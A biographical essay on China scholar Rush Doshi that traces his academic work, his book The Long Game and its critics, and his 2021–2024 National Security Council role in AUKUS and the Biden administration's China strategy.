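# Rush Doshi: a professional biography

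## Education and early career up to 2021

Rush Doshi is an American political scientist who studies China's foreign policy. He worked on China and Taiwan at President Joe Biden's National Security Council from 2021 to 2024, and he now holds posts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, and at Georgetown University in Washington. Most readers know him through *The Long Game* (2021), his book on what he sees as China's plan to displace the United States as the leading power. Rush Doshi's website and other biographies give this sequence:

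- 2011: bachelor's degree from Princeton University, then a Fulbright year in China and work as an analyst at two consulting firms
- 2018: doctorate from Harvard University
- 2018 to early 2021: postdoctoral fellow, then fellow, at both the Brookings Institution and Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center; founding director of the Brookings China Strategy Initiative
- 2021 to March 2024: National Security Council, at first as a director for China and later as deputy senior director for China and Taiwan
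- Since 2024: C.V. Starr senior fellow for Asia studies at CFR and director of the CFR China Strategy Initiative, a separate programme from the Brookings one; assistant professor at Georgetown

He is also an officer in the US Navy Reserve. *Rush Doshi*, a speaker biography from the technology policy institute ITIF, lists five years of service, and a biography of the same title from his literary agency, Aevitas Creative Management, identifies him as an intelligence officer.

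The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body whose staff advise the president on foreign and security policy and coordinate the departments. The staff work in directorates, each covering a region or subject and headed by a senior director, with a deputy senior director second in rank and directors below both. Because a new president brings in new staff, officials who lose their posts often move to think tanks such as Brookings, which publish research for government from outside it, and think-tank fellows often replace them. According to ICAS's *Rush Doshi*, an entry in a tracker of Biden's appointees, Doshi was one of many Brookings experts who moved into government in 2021. Tarun Chhabra and Emilie Kimball, who edited a Brookings book on China with him, had earlier moved in the opposite direction, after working on the NSC staff.

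### Princeton, Kunming and Harvard

At Princeton, Doshi studied public policy with a minor in East Asian studies. According to *Biden's China Team*, a 2023 China Focus profile, he also had a research job translating articles from Chinese foreign policy journals for Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton professor and veteran of the George W. Bush administration who wanted a tougher line on China. Friedberg used the translations for his book *A Contest for Supremacy*.

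Doshi's 142-page senior thesis was titled "China's Strategic Liberalism: Institutional Participation Under the Shadow of American Power". His supervisor was Robert Keohane, whose theory holds that states build and keep international institutions because they make cooperation easier, even when no dominant power enforces the rules. Judging by the title, Doshi examined a harder case, in which a state joins institutions for strategic reasons while facing a stronger state. He returned to the subject in *The Long Game*, where he argues, according to China Focus's summary, that China joins US-led bodies as part of an effort to weaken American power.

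After graduating he spent a year at Yunnan University in Kunming, China, on a US government Fulbright fellowship. He took graduate courses in foreign policy and worked mainly on relations between China and India, for which he could use both Mandarin and Hindi. He was still writing about India in 2020, when he argued in a book chapter that people were mostly wrong to expect Hindu nationalism to push India into confrontation with China. He wrote that Hindu nationalists define themselves against Islam far more than against China, that some of them admire Chinese methods, and that the worry about Beijing came from officials and other members of the elite.

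Back in Washington, Doshi worked as an analyst at two consulting firms, the Long Term Strategy Group and Rock Creek Global Advisors. His biographies also list an undated Arthur Liman fellowship at the State Department. He then entered Harvard's doctoral programme in government. In June 2018, while he was still a candidate, ChinaFile reported that he was using Chinese-language sources to study whether China had followed a grand strategy since the Cold War, meaning a plan that coordinates military, political and economic means towards long-term aims. Stephen Rosen chaired his dissertation committee, and Doshi completed his doctorate that year.

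Outside his dissertation, Doshi and four co-authors wrote *Beyond the San Hai*, a report on China's navy published in May 2017 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that concentrates on defence. The *san hai* are China's three near seas: the Yellow Sea, the East China Sea and the South China Sea. *Beyond the San Hai* predicted that by 2030 China would have close to 500 ships and a "blue-water" navy, able to operate across open oceans, and would be a military power in the Indian Ocean. It urged Washington to expand the US Navy to at least 350 ships, keep a warship permanently in the South China Sea and stop announcing freedom-of-navigation patrols in advance. It also proposed working with the Chinese navy against piracy and in disaster relief, and recommended that the United States engage with China's Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure.

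Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons published the other piece, "The Power of Ranking," in the journal *International Organization* in 2019. It examines the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it for firms to operate. The bank had no mandate over countries' business regulation, and critics doubted the index's accuracy. The paper proposes that governments cared about the index anyway because a public ranking changes what investors or voters think of a country, and they then press its government to change its rules and climb the ranking.

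The abstract, reprinted in Erickson's *The Rush Doshi Bookshelf* (2021), describes several kinds of test. The three authors showed that the index dominated its market, then used media coverage and observational data to link it to regulatory changes. They ran an experiment on US portfolio managers to see whether the rankings moved investor sentiment, and they traced India's effort, over several years and across many agencies, to improve its ranking. They concluded that states respond to a public ranking and that some reorganise their bureaucracies to do better in it. No single test would settle the matter, since governments may reform for other reasons and an experiment with fund managers does not reproduce a capital market, so the argument depends on the tests supporting the same conclusion.

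### Brookings and Yale

Before entering government, Doshi held a joint appointment as a Brookings-Yale Postdoctoral Research Fellow, according to *Rush Doshi*, a witness biography from the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). He later became a fellow of each institution, also before entering government.

At Brookings he founded and directed the Brookings China Strategy Initiative. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Rush Doshi*, the project acquired, digitised and analysed open sources in Mandarin and compared them with what China did. Doshi and his team searched party documents, speeches and policy reports for recurring phrases, looked at the context of each, and checked whether changes in wording coincided with changes in strategy, according to China Focus. He also helped lead Global China, a wider Brookings programme on China's influence abroad.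 As one of the first Wilson China fellows, he wrote a paper for the Wilson Center on Chinese ambitions in the Arctic and Antarctica (2021).

At Yale he managed a project to audit and improve the arrangements the United States and China use to handle military crises. In November 2020 he published recommendations on the subject as a chapter of Brookings' *The future of US policy toward China*.

Doshi (2020) compared US-China safeguards against military crises with those of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow had a detailed agreement on incidents at sea, another on dangerous military activities, and a long-running arms control process. Washington and Beijing had weaker imitations. Their memoranda on naval and air encounters were not binding and left out China's coast guard and its maritime militia, a force of fishing and other civilian vessels that serves the state. The two governments rarely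 used their emergency lines, even after US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or when a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Doshi mostly blamed Beijing but saw some room for progress, because China's stronger military had less weakness to hide and because the two forces now met all over the world, which gave both an interest in avoiding accidents.

He made six recommendations. The first was that both governments should keep crisis channels open even when relations were bad, with Washington insisting on reciprocity. The second was to extend the maritime agreements to the coast guard and militia and make them as detailed as the old US-Soviet one. The third was to adopt a code of conduct for space and cyberspace, limits on peacetime interference with command systems, and a hotline for space. He expected any shooting war to spread quickly to both domains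 because both militaries depend on satellites and networks.

In his fourth recommendation, on emerging technologies, Doshi called for agreements on the escalation risks of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and of bioweapons made with gene editing. The two sides could discuss these risks in a new high-level dialogue or in part of the talks that their joint military staffs had begun in 2017. His last two recommendations were more routine contact between the forces, so that each would learn how the other operates, and more attention from the leaders, since nothing would happen on the Chinese side without Xi Jinping's approval.

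Doshi admitted that the prospects were limited. His first recommendation, that both sides stop linking crisis channels to politics, soon suffered a setback. In August 2022 China cut off military communications in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives.

### Testimony and research on technology

Doshi gave his first long statement on technology policy on 30 July 2020, when he testified to the security subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. In his testimony, *The United States, China, and the contest for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, he told the senators that China was trying to displace the United States as the world's technology leader, for geopolitical as well as commercial reasons. Xi has adopted the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" from the World Economic Forum to describe the changes brought by artificial intelligence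 (AI), big data, quantum information and biotechnology.

According to Doshi, Chinese strategists reason from history. They argue that Britain led the first industrial revolution and won an empire, and the United States led the second and third and became the dominant power, so the country that leads the fourth will lead the world. This version of the argument comes from a commentary on the website of a Communist Party journal, apparently written under a pseudonym, and Doshi acknowledged that party officials are usually more guarded. The evidence is therefore stronger for what Chinese commentators say to one another than for a decision by China's leaders. Xi's speeches do support part of the argument, since he spoke of a decisive decade and a chance to leapfrog competitors.

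Doshi then listed four advantages that China believes it has:

- **Research money.** China's total spending on research and development roughly equalled America's, from a smaller economy. On AI, he said, China spent at least as much as the United States and probably more, citing a Georgetown study of public spending whose authors called their findings provisional.
- **Institutions that can direct industry.** He pointed to a $1.4 trillion plan for digital infrastructure over five to six years and to a target of AI leadership by 2030.
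- **Manufacturing.** Chinese scholars argued that American inventions are worth little if only Chinese factories can make them.
- **Technical standards.** Chinese firms earn royalties when a standard uses their patents, and they can build their preferences into it. The telecoms company ZTE, for example, had proposed a street-light standard that would leave room for video monitoring.

His main American example was Intel. The company had fallen behind in making its most advanced chips, and Doshi told the senators that it would probably outsource most of that work. According to the press report he cited, Intel was still considering this. He argued that investors might find outsourcing efficient, but the country would lose practical knowledge that only people who make chips have, and rebuilding it could take decades. He said subsidies alone would not be enough, because Taiwan and South Korea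 had networks of engineers and suppliers that could absorb one company's mistake.

He asked Congress for a body to audit supply chains, stress tests like those for banks, a national competitiveness strategy every four years, easier immigration for skilled workers, and action against monopolies in critical industries. He also wanted joint research with allies and a coordinated effort on standards. He proposed a four-fold increase in federal research spending in a heading, but a doubling or tripling in the paragraph beneath it. Starting from his figure of 0.61 percent of GDP, the first would raise spending to about 2.4 percent and the second to between 1.2 and 1.8 percent. He mentioned export controls, which forbid or license the sale of technology abroad, only briefly at the end of a list of ways to encourage manufacturing at home.

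The second technology project applied the close reading of Chinese texts to telecommunications. *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in 2020 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei offered a Western periodical ten articles favourable to the company and asked to review them before publication. Doshi and his three co-authors compared such messages with what Chinese leaders, officials and scholars told one another, and found "two voices". Foreign audiences heard about open markets and cooperation, while domestic audiences heard that markets cannot supply core technologies, that foreign equipment is a security risk, and that whoever writes the standards gains power over everyone else.

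The most quantifiable evidence is the use of "cyber great power", a phrase Xi introduced in 2014. It appears in the titles of almost all his major domestic speeches on the subject, but only once in six years of remarks by Foreign Ministry spokespersons. Doshi and his three co-authors infer that Beijing deliberately plays down its ambitions to foreign audiences. The gap is striking, but some difference in vocabulary is to be expected, because spokespersons answer reporters' questions while the domestic material includes strategy speeches and dozens of specialist journals. Doshi and his co-authors also quote Xi using the phrase in 2015 at the World Internet Conference, an international gathering that China hosts, so he did not hide it from foreigners altogether.

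The double standard on security is easier to establish. Chinese diplomats dismissed foreign worries about Huawei as a "lame excuse", while Xi told a domestic audience that foreign control of core technology was China's "biggest hidden danger". These official statements on the same question contradict each other. The evidence is weaker for a further finding, that Beijing might see commercial networks abroad as a way to project offensive power. This finding draws on commercial and academic writers, whom Doshi and his colleagues rank below Xi as evidence, and the two quotations beside it in their summary are about combining military and civilian resources. They word the finding as a possibility, which seems right. The US State Department helped pay for the research, according to the disclosures in Brookings' web edition of *China as a ‘cyber great power’*.

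### Kurt Campbell and the presidential campaigns

During these years Doshi also worked for Kurt Campbell, a former senior diplomat for Asia who was chief executive of The Asia Group, a consulting firm. By June 2018, while finishing his doctorate, Doshi was Campbell's special adviser. The two wrote together from that year on, and their articles in *Foreign Affairs*, CFR's magazine, come close to a policy programme for the next administration.

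In March 2020, Doshi and Kurt Campbell warned that the coronavirus could be America's "Suez moment", a reference to the failed 1956 intervention that exposed Britain's decline. They wrote that China was presenting itself as the leader of the global response while Washington faltered. In December, after Biden's election, they were more hopeful. They argued that decline was "less a condition than a choice", and that competition with China was one of the few causes that might bring Republicans and Democrats together to rebuild the country's strength.

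"How America Can Shore Up Asian Order", published on 12 January 2021, was the most specific article. It opens with Henry Kissinger's doctoral dissertation, on the statesmen who settled Europe after Napoleon, and turns to Asia's need for a similar balance. Campbell and Doshi wanted the United States to stop pursuing military primacy for its own sake and buy more of what China was buying, such as missiles, drones and underwater vehicles. They also wanted to spread American forces more widely across the region. They proposed several coalitions, each with its own purpose, instead of one grand alliance, so that smaller states could work with Washington without shutting China out. Years later they developed their thinking about partners into the idea of "allied scale", the pooling of capacity to match China's size.

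Doshi had by then advised the presidential campaigns of Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Joe Biden in 2020 as a member of their Asia policy working groups. ITIF calls him the coordinator of the Biden group, while his own website lists him only as a member. Coursalytics' *Rush Doshi*, a copy of his Brookings biography from that year, describes this work as informal advice given outside his Brookings job.

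Campbell became Biden's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific at the NSC, and Doshi joined the staff as a director for China. On 28 April 2021, his colleague Michael O'Hanlon stood in for him at a Brookings event on the institution's telecommunications research, explaining that Doshi had gone into the administration (Brookings, 2021).

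## The Long Game: from Harvard dissertation to book

In his 2018 dissertation, "The Long Game: Chinese Grand Strategy After the Cold War", Doshi asked whether China had followed a grand strategy at all. Many specialists thought it had not. Wang Jisi, a former dean at Peking University, doubted that any single strategy could cover all of China's interests. Jeffrey Bader, a former White House official, was unconvinced that Xi wanted to push the United States out of Asia. The best-known book arguing that China did have a strategy, Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, described a secret plan dating from 1949 and relied heavily on anecdote. Doshi thought that those who believed in a strategy were closer to the truth but had never made a case that could persuade a sceptic.

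Oxford University Press published *The Long Game* in July 2021 with a new subtitle that states its conclusion, "China's Grand Strategy to Displace American Order". The book covers events after the dissertation, above all the coronavirus pandemic. Doshi had tried out parts of the argument between the two. In a 2019 book chapter he applied his terms "blunting" and "building" to Chinese finance, and in an article the same year he argued that China's assertiveness began under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. The part on China's global ambitions apparently grew late, since the contents list that Erickson posted in May 2021 has one chapter on them and the published book has two.

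### How to find a grand strategy

In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) counts a plan as a grand strategy only if it is intentional and the state coordinates its military, economic and political tools to carry it out. A country with large ambitions therefore has no grand strategy if its trade policy works against its military policy. Doshi thinks most great powers lack a grand strategy.

To show that a grand strategy exists, Doshi requires three kinds of evidence: strategic concepts in authoritative texts, institutions that can coordinate different policy instruments, and behaviour that matches the texts. He calls this approach falsifiable because a failure on any of the three would count against his claim. In China's case, the institution is the Communist Party. Its centralised, Leninist structure lets it direct many parts of the state at once, and its nationalism gives it the goal of restoring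 China's rank in the world by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

The texts take more work because no master document sets out the strategy. Doshi built a database of leaders' speeches, memoirs and daily records, some of which officials had leaked or posted online by accident. He then ranked what he found, partly by the Party's own terms, in which a "line" stands above a "guideline" and a "guideline" above a "policy". The strategic guideline outranks the military and diplomatic ones and has changed only a handful of times. An appendix sorts the sources into five types by authority, with speeches to officials at home ranked above speeches to foreigners.

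Doshi takes his dates from changes in the highest-ranking phrases. *Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (Doshi, 2021), an excerpt from the book, traces one phrase from its origin. In 1872, as foreign powers closed in on China, the Qing official Li Hongzhang lamented changes not seen in three thousand years. The modern version, "great changes unseen in a century", appears in a 2009 essay on the financial crisis by Yuan Peng, a scholar at the think tank of China's main intelligence service. A few others used it in the following years, and then it largely disappeared from official language.

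The phrase returned in January 2017, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration, in an essay by the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi. The next month Xi told a national security meeting that the "international balance of forces" was changing profoundly. An official commentary for party members took his speech as a sign that the era of "hiding capabilities and biding time", the guideline since the end of the Cold War, was over. Late that year Xi used the phrase himself before China's assembled ambassadors, to whom leaders have often announced changes of strategy. It has since appeared in dozens of his speeches. Doshi reads terms such as "balance of forces" and "multipolarity" as polite ways of describing American power relative to China's.

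This is good evidence that official language changed in 2017. It is less certain that the strategy changed with it, because "great changes" describes the world rather than setting a guideline. At the book's launch, recorded in Brookings' *The Long Game* (2021), Doshi acknowledged that the third period lacked "as clean a shift in strategic guidelines" as the others, and he later referred to it as a phase "if it can be said to exist".

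### Blunting, building and expansion

In Doshi's theory, a dominant power controls other states by coercing them, offering them benefits and persuading them that its leadership is legitimate. A rising power that wants to replace it without a war must first weaken the dominant power's control over it, which Doshi calls blunting. Then it can build control over its neighbours. It can do both worldwide only when it is secure in its region. The timing depends on how strong and threatening the rising power's leaders believe the dominant power is.

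Doshi dates blunting from 1989 to 2008. Beijing and Washington had worked together against the Soviet Union during the 1980s, but three events changed the relationship. The Tiananmen protests convinced party leaders that American ideas could bring them down. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces quickly destroyed an Iraqi army whose weapons resembled China's. The Soviet collapse removed the common enemy. China's leaders responded quietly. They joined regional bodies such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum partly to stop them from turning into an Asian NATO, and they sought permanent trading rights so that Congress could no longer threaten each year to withdraw them. Doshi notes that even as China was joining the World Trade Organization with American support, President Jiang Zemin warned senior officials that Western forces hoped to use China's membership to overthrow its political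 system.

Building began with the 2008 financial crisis, which persuaded Beijing that the United States was weakening. At a conference of ambassadors in 2009, Hu Jintao revised the old guideline to stress "actively accomplishing something". China then founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, launched the Belt and Road programme and punished neighbours with economic sanctions. Doshi rejects the common view that Xi's personality explains China's conduct, mainly because this period began under Hu and continued into Xi's first term.

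Michael O'Hanlon, who interviewed Doshi at the launch, asked why so many other shocks had not changed the strategy, among them the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the invasion of Iraq. Doshi answered that those events confirmed Beijing's existing belief that America was powerful and dangerous, while the financial crisis contradicted it. The answer is consistent with his theory, though David Edelstein, a Georgetown professor on the panel that followed, wondered why America's long struggles in Iraq and Afghanistan had not had the same effect as the crisis.

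The third strategy, expansion, followed Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Trump's election in 2016. The West's poor early response to the pandemic reinforced it. According to Doshi, Beijing concluded that the United States was retreating from the world but starting to see China as a rival. Beijing now aims to lead international institutions, dominate new technologies and field a military with bases around the world.

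The book's periods make more sense as changes of emphasis, with blunting continuing alongside building. The book dates the shift from blunting to building to the 2008 crisis, but in a January 2020 commentary that Erickson reprints, Doshi described a "ten-year blunting strategy" against American financial power that began with that crisis.

### The navy's move to aircraft carriers

The Chinese navy best illustrates the method. China was interested in aircraft carriers long before it had one. Doshi told the launch audience that in the 1980s Washington allowed the sale of a carrier hull for Chinese engineers to study. Yet for two decades China instead spent its money on building the world's largest stock of naval mines, the world's largest submarine fleet and the first ballistic missile designed to hit ships.

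These are weapons of sea denial, which keep an enemy out of an area of water without controlling it. Doshi finds the reasoning in military texts written after the Gulf War, which called for building "whatever the enemy fears" and for catching up in only some areas. Carriers are tools of sea control. They let a navy hold distant waters and land troops, but American forces could have sunk them, and they would have alarmed the neighbours Beijing was trying to reassure.

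After 2008, China's official texts and military investments both changed. Hu had earlier spoken of shelving territorial disputes and developing disputed areas jointly, but in 2009 he called for more "offensive moves". China then invested heavily in carriers, large surface ships, amphibious forces, marines and overseas bases.

Doshi has to show that nothing else explains this sequence as well. Many analysts believe the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 turned China towards missiles and submarines. He replies that China made the main decisions, and recorded them in military guidelines, before the crisis, soon after the Gulf War. If his dating is right, the crisis can't explain them. Another possible explanation is that the armed forces lobbied for these weapons, but the military had wanted carriers and the leadership refused.

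Growing wealth and skill are much harder to rule out. Edelstein asked why China's own rise, independent of events in America, could not have driven the change. Doshi's earlier research lends this explanation some support. In a 2016 chapter, which Erickson summarises, Doshi and Daniel Alderman found that China's military shipbuilders earned up to 90 percent of their revenue from commercial work, and that civilian technology had helped them least in integrating a warship's systems. Both limited capacity and strategy may therefore have delayed the carriers. Doshi can point to Chinese texts that give strategic reasons for waiting. But money, shipyards and confidence were all growing around 2008, and a single case cannot separate their effects. He writes that the crisis "accelerated" the shift, which implies that the shift had already started.

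Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military at Stanford, points out in *China's Grand Strategy* (2022) that the number of Chinese destroyers rose between 2000 and 2010 while the number of submarines fell. She accepts that denial was the priority in those years, and the destroyers could serve it too because they were at first meant mainly to fight other surface ships. Still, the growth of the surface fleet looks more like a gradual transition than a turn in 2008.

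### Technology and the American response

The book's discussion of technology continues Doshi's 2020 Senate testimony. He writes that China hopes to "seize the commanding heights" of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, from AI to quantum computing, as part of its plan to overtake the United States. He treats AI as one of several sources of national power. Doshi reports that China spends at least ten times as much as the United States on quantum computing, and he again describes the advantage that Chinese scholars see in their country's factories.

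A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books considered this the weakest part of the book, noting that "semiconductor" is missing from the index and that Doshi does not discuss the Trump administration's restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The criticism is fair, because those restrictions were Washington's most direct attempt to stop the technological rise that Doshi describes, and a reader would want to know whether he thought they were working.

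Doshi advises the United States to copy China's blunting strategy and make Chinese control expensive, without matching Beijing "dollar-for-dollar, ship-for-ship, or loan-for-loan". A missile, for example, costs far less than the ship it can sink. He would spread missiles, drones and small bases across the Pacific and help countries from Japan to Indonesia arm themselves in the same way. This would create a "No Man's Sea" near China's coast that neither side could control. He rejects efforts to bring down the Communist Party because he thinks they would probably end in all-out confrontation, and he opposes a grand bargain because it underestimates China's ambitions.

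Doshi applies the same reasoning to political and economic measures. He wants the United States to join Chinese-led institutions to dilute Beijing's influence in them, train poorer countries to examine Chinese loans, and support journalists who investigate Chinese corruption. He also wants it to rebuild its own order through alliances, research spending, industrial policy and perhaps a digital dollar. Partners later became more central to his thinking, as in the case for "allied scale" he discussed with ChinaTalk.

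Charles Dunst of the consultancy Eurasia Group doubted that much of this was politically possible. In CFR's *A Review of Rush Doshi’s “The Long Game”*, he argued that American voters did not want to spend more on defence or foreign aid, and that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines would not risk their trade with China by accepting such weapons. He also disliked Doshi's idea of warning countries that any Chinese base on their soil could become a target, because some would take this as a threat. His main complaint was that Doshi offered too little to counter Chinese development finance, which came to $462 billion between 2008 and 2019. Doshi's proposal to train officials to read loan contracts would not give their countries another source of loans.

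Mastro raised military objections. She wrote that denial weapons might deter an invasion of Taiwan but do little to stop China from extending its control in the East and South China Seas through coast guard patrols and similar pressure short of open force. She also questioned whether the United States should obstruct Chinese bases abroad at all, because they are expensive and Beijing would bear the cost. That argument is strong by Doshi's own standard of making China pay more.

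### Reception

Most specialists who reviewed the book admired it, including those who disagreed with parts of it. Peter Mattis, a former congressional staff director who writes on Chinese intelligence, called it almost certainly the most important book on China's foreign policy since John Garver's *China's Quest*. The review in The Asan Forum's *Washington Insights* ranked it first among such books in any language. Reviewers also searched the book for clues to President Biden's policy because Doshi had joined the National Security Council by then, although Doshi had finished it before entering government.

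At the Brookings launch, Jude Blanchette, who ran a project on Chinese sources at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raised the problem of selective quotation. The Party publishes so many documents that one researcher could collect leaders' promises of cooperation, another could collect their talk of struggle, and each could write a convincing book. In 2017, for example, Xi told foreign visitors that China's model was only for China. Blanchette did not believe him and assumed that Doshi would not either, but he wanted to know what rule an analyst uses to discount one statement and trust another.

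Doshi had spoken before the panel began, so Jackie Deal, head of the Long Term Strategy Group, where Doshi once worked, replied for him. She cited his appendix, which ranks internal speeches above those for foreigners. The ranking explains why he would discount Xi's remark to visitors, but not how he chose among documents of equal rank, and he did not always follow it. Mattis (2021) showed in *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy* that Doshi had treated the slogan "community of common destiny" as mainly regional, although a government white paper had already applied it to the whole world. The mistake made China look less ambitious than Mattis thinks it is, so it does not suggest that Doshi picked his evidence to alarm readers.

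The problem is most serious in the chapters on expansion. Doshi concedes that Xi's language on American decline is often indirect. The clearest predictions that China will overtake the United States by mid-century come from academics, an editorial by the state news agency Xinhua and an article published under a pseudonym. His boldest claim therefore relies more than his others on sources he himself ranks lower.

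Other reviewers thought he made the Party look too united. Mattis called the neglect of its "vicious internal politics" the book's main drawback, though he suspected party leaders had fought more over who held power than over what to do with it. The reviewer for The Asan Forum noted that in the early 2000s some Chinese scholars and officials sincerely wanted a cooperative Asian order that China would not dominate, and that in 2003 a few tried to promote "new thinking" on Japan. They lost, but their defeat was not inevitable.

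Doshi's answer, in the book and at the launch, is that the Party's central leadership sets the strategic guideline and that the guideline has outlasted individual leaders. He added that a grand strategy accounts only for a state's "major muscle movements", such as which weapons it buys and which institutions it founds. This is a good answer to the idea that Xi alone changed China's course. It is a much weaker answer to the Asan Forum's criticism, because authoritative documents record what the leadership agreed on after the argument was over, so a method that ranks them highest will tend to find consensus whether or not the leaders had disagreed.

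The hardest objection concerns China's intentions. Edelstein noted that scholars still disagreed over whether China was seeking dominance, reacting to an America arming for its own defence, or simply protecting one-party rule at home. Much of China's behaviour fits all three explanations. Goldstein (2020), in *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping*, also finds a single goal, national rejuvenation, which China's leaders have pursued in three different ways since 1992. In his account, however, Xi still tries to reassure other countries, as his predecessors did, while working to reform some parts of the international system and resist others. Doshi answers the objection by requiring that words, institutions and actions all agree. For the years up to 2016, this persuaded even Mastro, who called his account of blunting and building well argued.

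She did not accept Doshi's claim of global expansion. In her reading, Chinese leaders wanted power first and would decide later how to use it, and most of their activity abroad still served regional aims. China continued to reject alliances and military interventions overseas, and many Chinese analysts saw America's network of bases as a problem China should not copy. When the book came out, China had one overseas military base, in Djibouti. Doshi had written that China's global presence would probably be much lighter than America's. That qualification is sensible, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a few ports and a small base could be the start of a worldwide military role or simply a way to protect trade.

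## On the National Security Council, 2021 to 2024

Doshi joined the NSC staff in early 2021 as a director for China and left in March 2024 as deputy senior director for China and Taiwan. Laura Rosenberger, a former Obama administration official, headed his office until March 2023. In February 2023 the White House announced her departure, chose Sarah Beran of the State Department to replace her, and promoted Doshi from China director to Beran's deputy, according to the South China Morning Post. China Focus gave his title before the promotion as senior adviser for China and Taiwan, so he probably held that title between the other two, though no account gives the dates. Reuters called him the senior director, which was Rosenberger's post.

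Biden's team created the office by splitting the NSC's single Asia directorate into three: China and Taiwan, East Asia and Oceania, and South Asia. Kurt Campbell coordinated all three. Chivvis and Hsia (2026) describe the change in *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They interviewed 33 former officials and quote Doshi, so their account relies heavily on the people it assesses, though it is more independent than his employers' biographies.

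The China and Taiwan directorate coordinated the departments' work on China and led the White House's direct diplomacy with Beijing. It had unusual influence at first because NSC staff could start immediately, while senior appointees in the departments had to wait for Senate confirmation. Some departments complained that the White House was running too much of the policy, and some former White House officials later agreed that the process had been "NSC-heavy".

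### AUKUS

For five months in 2021, Doshi was the US government's lead action officer for the negotiations that launched AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Sue Mi Terry and Rush Doshi as Asia Fellows*. An action officer manages the daily work on an issue by collecting departments' positions, drafting papers, arranging meetings and following up on unfinished tasks, while more senior officials make the decisions. A mid-ranking official in this job can have a lot of influence over details but is not the chief negotiator.

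Australia had ordered diesel-electric submarines from France but now doubted they would be good enough. According to *The Tripartite Australian Submarine Negotiations* (Nicholson, 2021), it wanted nuclear-powered ones, which American officials described as fast, quiet and very long-range. In April 2021 Andrew Shearer, Australia's intelligence chief, persuaded Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to start an intensive study of whether this was possible. About 200 officials from the three countries later spent two weeks working out the basic terms, and their leaders announced the partnership in mid-September. The United States had shared this submarine technology only once before.

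The period from April to September matches the five months in Doshi's biography. But the Carnegie Endowment's history of the talks does not mention him, and the interviewer at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credited Campbell with a "critical role". The evidence for Doshi's part comes from his employers and his own website. Still, the claim is specific, and officials in three governments would know if it were false.

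France learned of the plan at the last moment and recalled its ambassador from Washington for the first time. Key American negotiators, whom the Carnegie history doesn't name, offered to resign, but Biden refused. Breaking Defense's *Almost a melding of US, UK, Aussie services coming* (2021) reported that Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, took charge of the American side after the launch. The three countries needed another year and a half to agree on a technical plan, under which the new class of submarine will not go to sea before the 2040s.

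### "Invest, align, compete"

Doshi's website, CFR and Georgetown University's *Security Studies Program welcomes Rush Doshi to Faculty* all credit him with drafting the administration's China strategy. The Carnegie history supports this indirectly, reporting that his directorate led the drafting while working closely with Sullivan and with other offices on subjects such as technology. By the end of 2021, a classified 27-page document had gone to the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that settles major security questions, and Biden had edited it himself. Doshi may well have written much of the text, but many other people also shaped the strategy.

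Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented the main ideas in a speech on 26 May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had delayed it. "Invest" meant rebuilding American industry, technology and infrastructure. "Align" meant working with allies and partners. The drafters had first considered "uniting" other countries behind the United States, but changed the word after experts warned that many governments did not want to choose sides. "Compete" meant opposing China where interests clashed while using diplomacy to prevent a war.

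This last part became known as managed competition. Officials thought that neither country could defeat the other without suffering unacceptable harm, so they aimed for an indefinite steady state in which both accepted the rivalry and kept it under control. They also hoped to persuade Beijing to accept "competition" as a description of the relationship, but Chinese diplomats resisted the term because they took it to mean that one side had to lose.

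### Taiwan and the summits

According to Georgetown University, Doshi also "formulated" policy on relations across the Taiwan Strait. Most of that policy was decades old. The United States sells Taiwan weapons, does not support its independence, and leaves unclear whether American forces would defend the island, a position known as strategic ambiguity. Biden said at least four times that they would, and each time the White House said that the policy had not changed.

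In early 2022 a small group of NSC officials decided that the United States should do more to reassure Beijing that it was not seeking Taiwan's independence. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August, which the White House had tried to prevent, undid much of the effort. China fired missiles over the island, suspended talks on climate and drugs, and remained more militarily active around Taiwan afterwards. The administration kept selling Taiwan weapons, worth more than $5 billion over its term, and privately warned its leaders against steps towards independence. The Carnegie Endowment history does not identify Doshi's part in any of these decisions, so Georgetown's description is the main evidence that he shaped them.

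His part in the diplomacy is better documented. Georgetown says he staffed more than a dozen meetings with Chinese officials for Biden or Sullivan, and his website includes the Bali and Woodside summits among them. Staffing a meeting usually means preparing the agenda, briefing papers and talking points, then following up on what the two sides agreed.

Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, on 14 November 2022, when contact between their governments had almost stopped. White House officials wanted to "put a floor under the relationship". Doshi told the Carnegie researchers that when interests conflict, diplomacy has to "manage the difference in perceptions", and much of the meeting went to explaining American intentions. The two leaders set up working groups on the world economy, planned new talks on climate, public health and food, and agreed that Blinken would visit China. They also provisionally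 agreed to open a private channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat.

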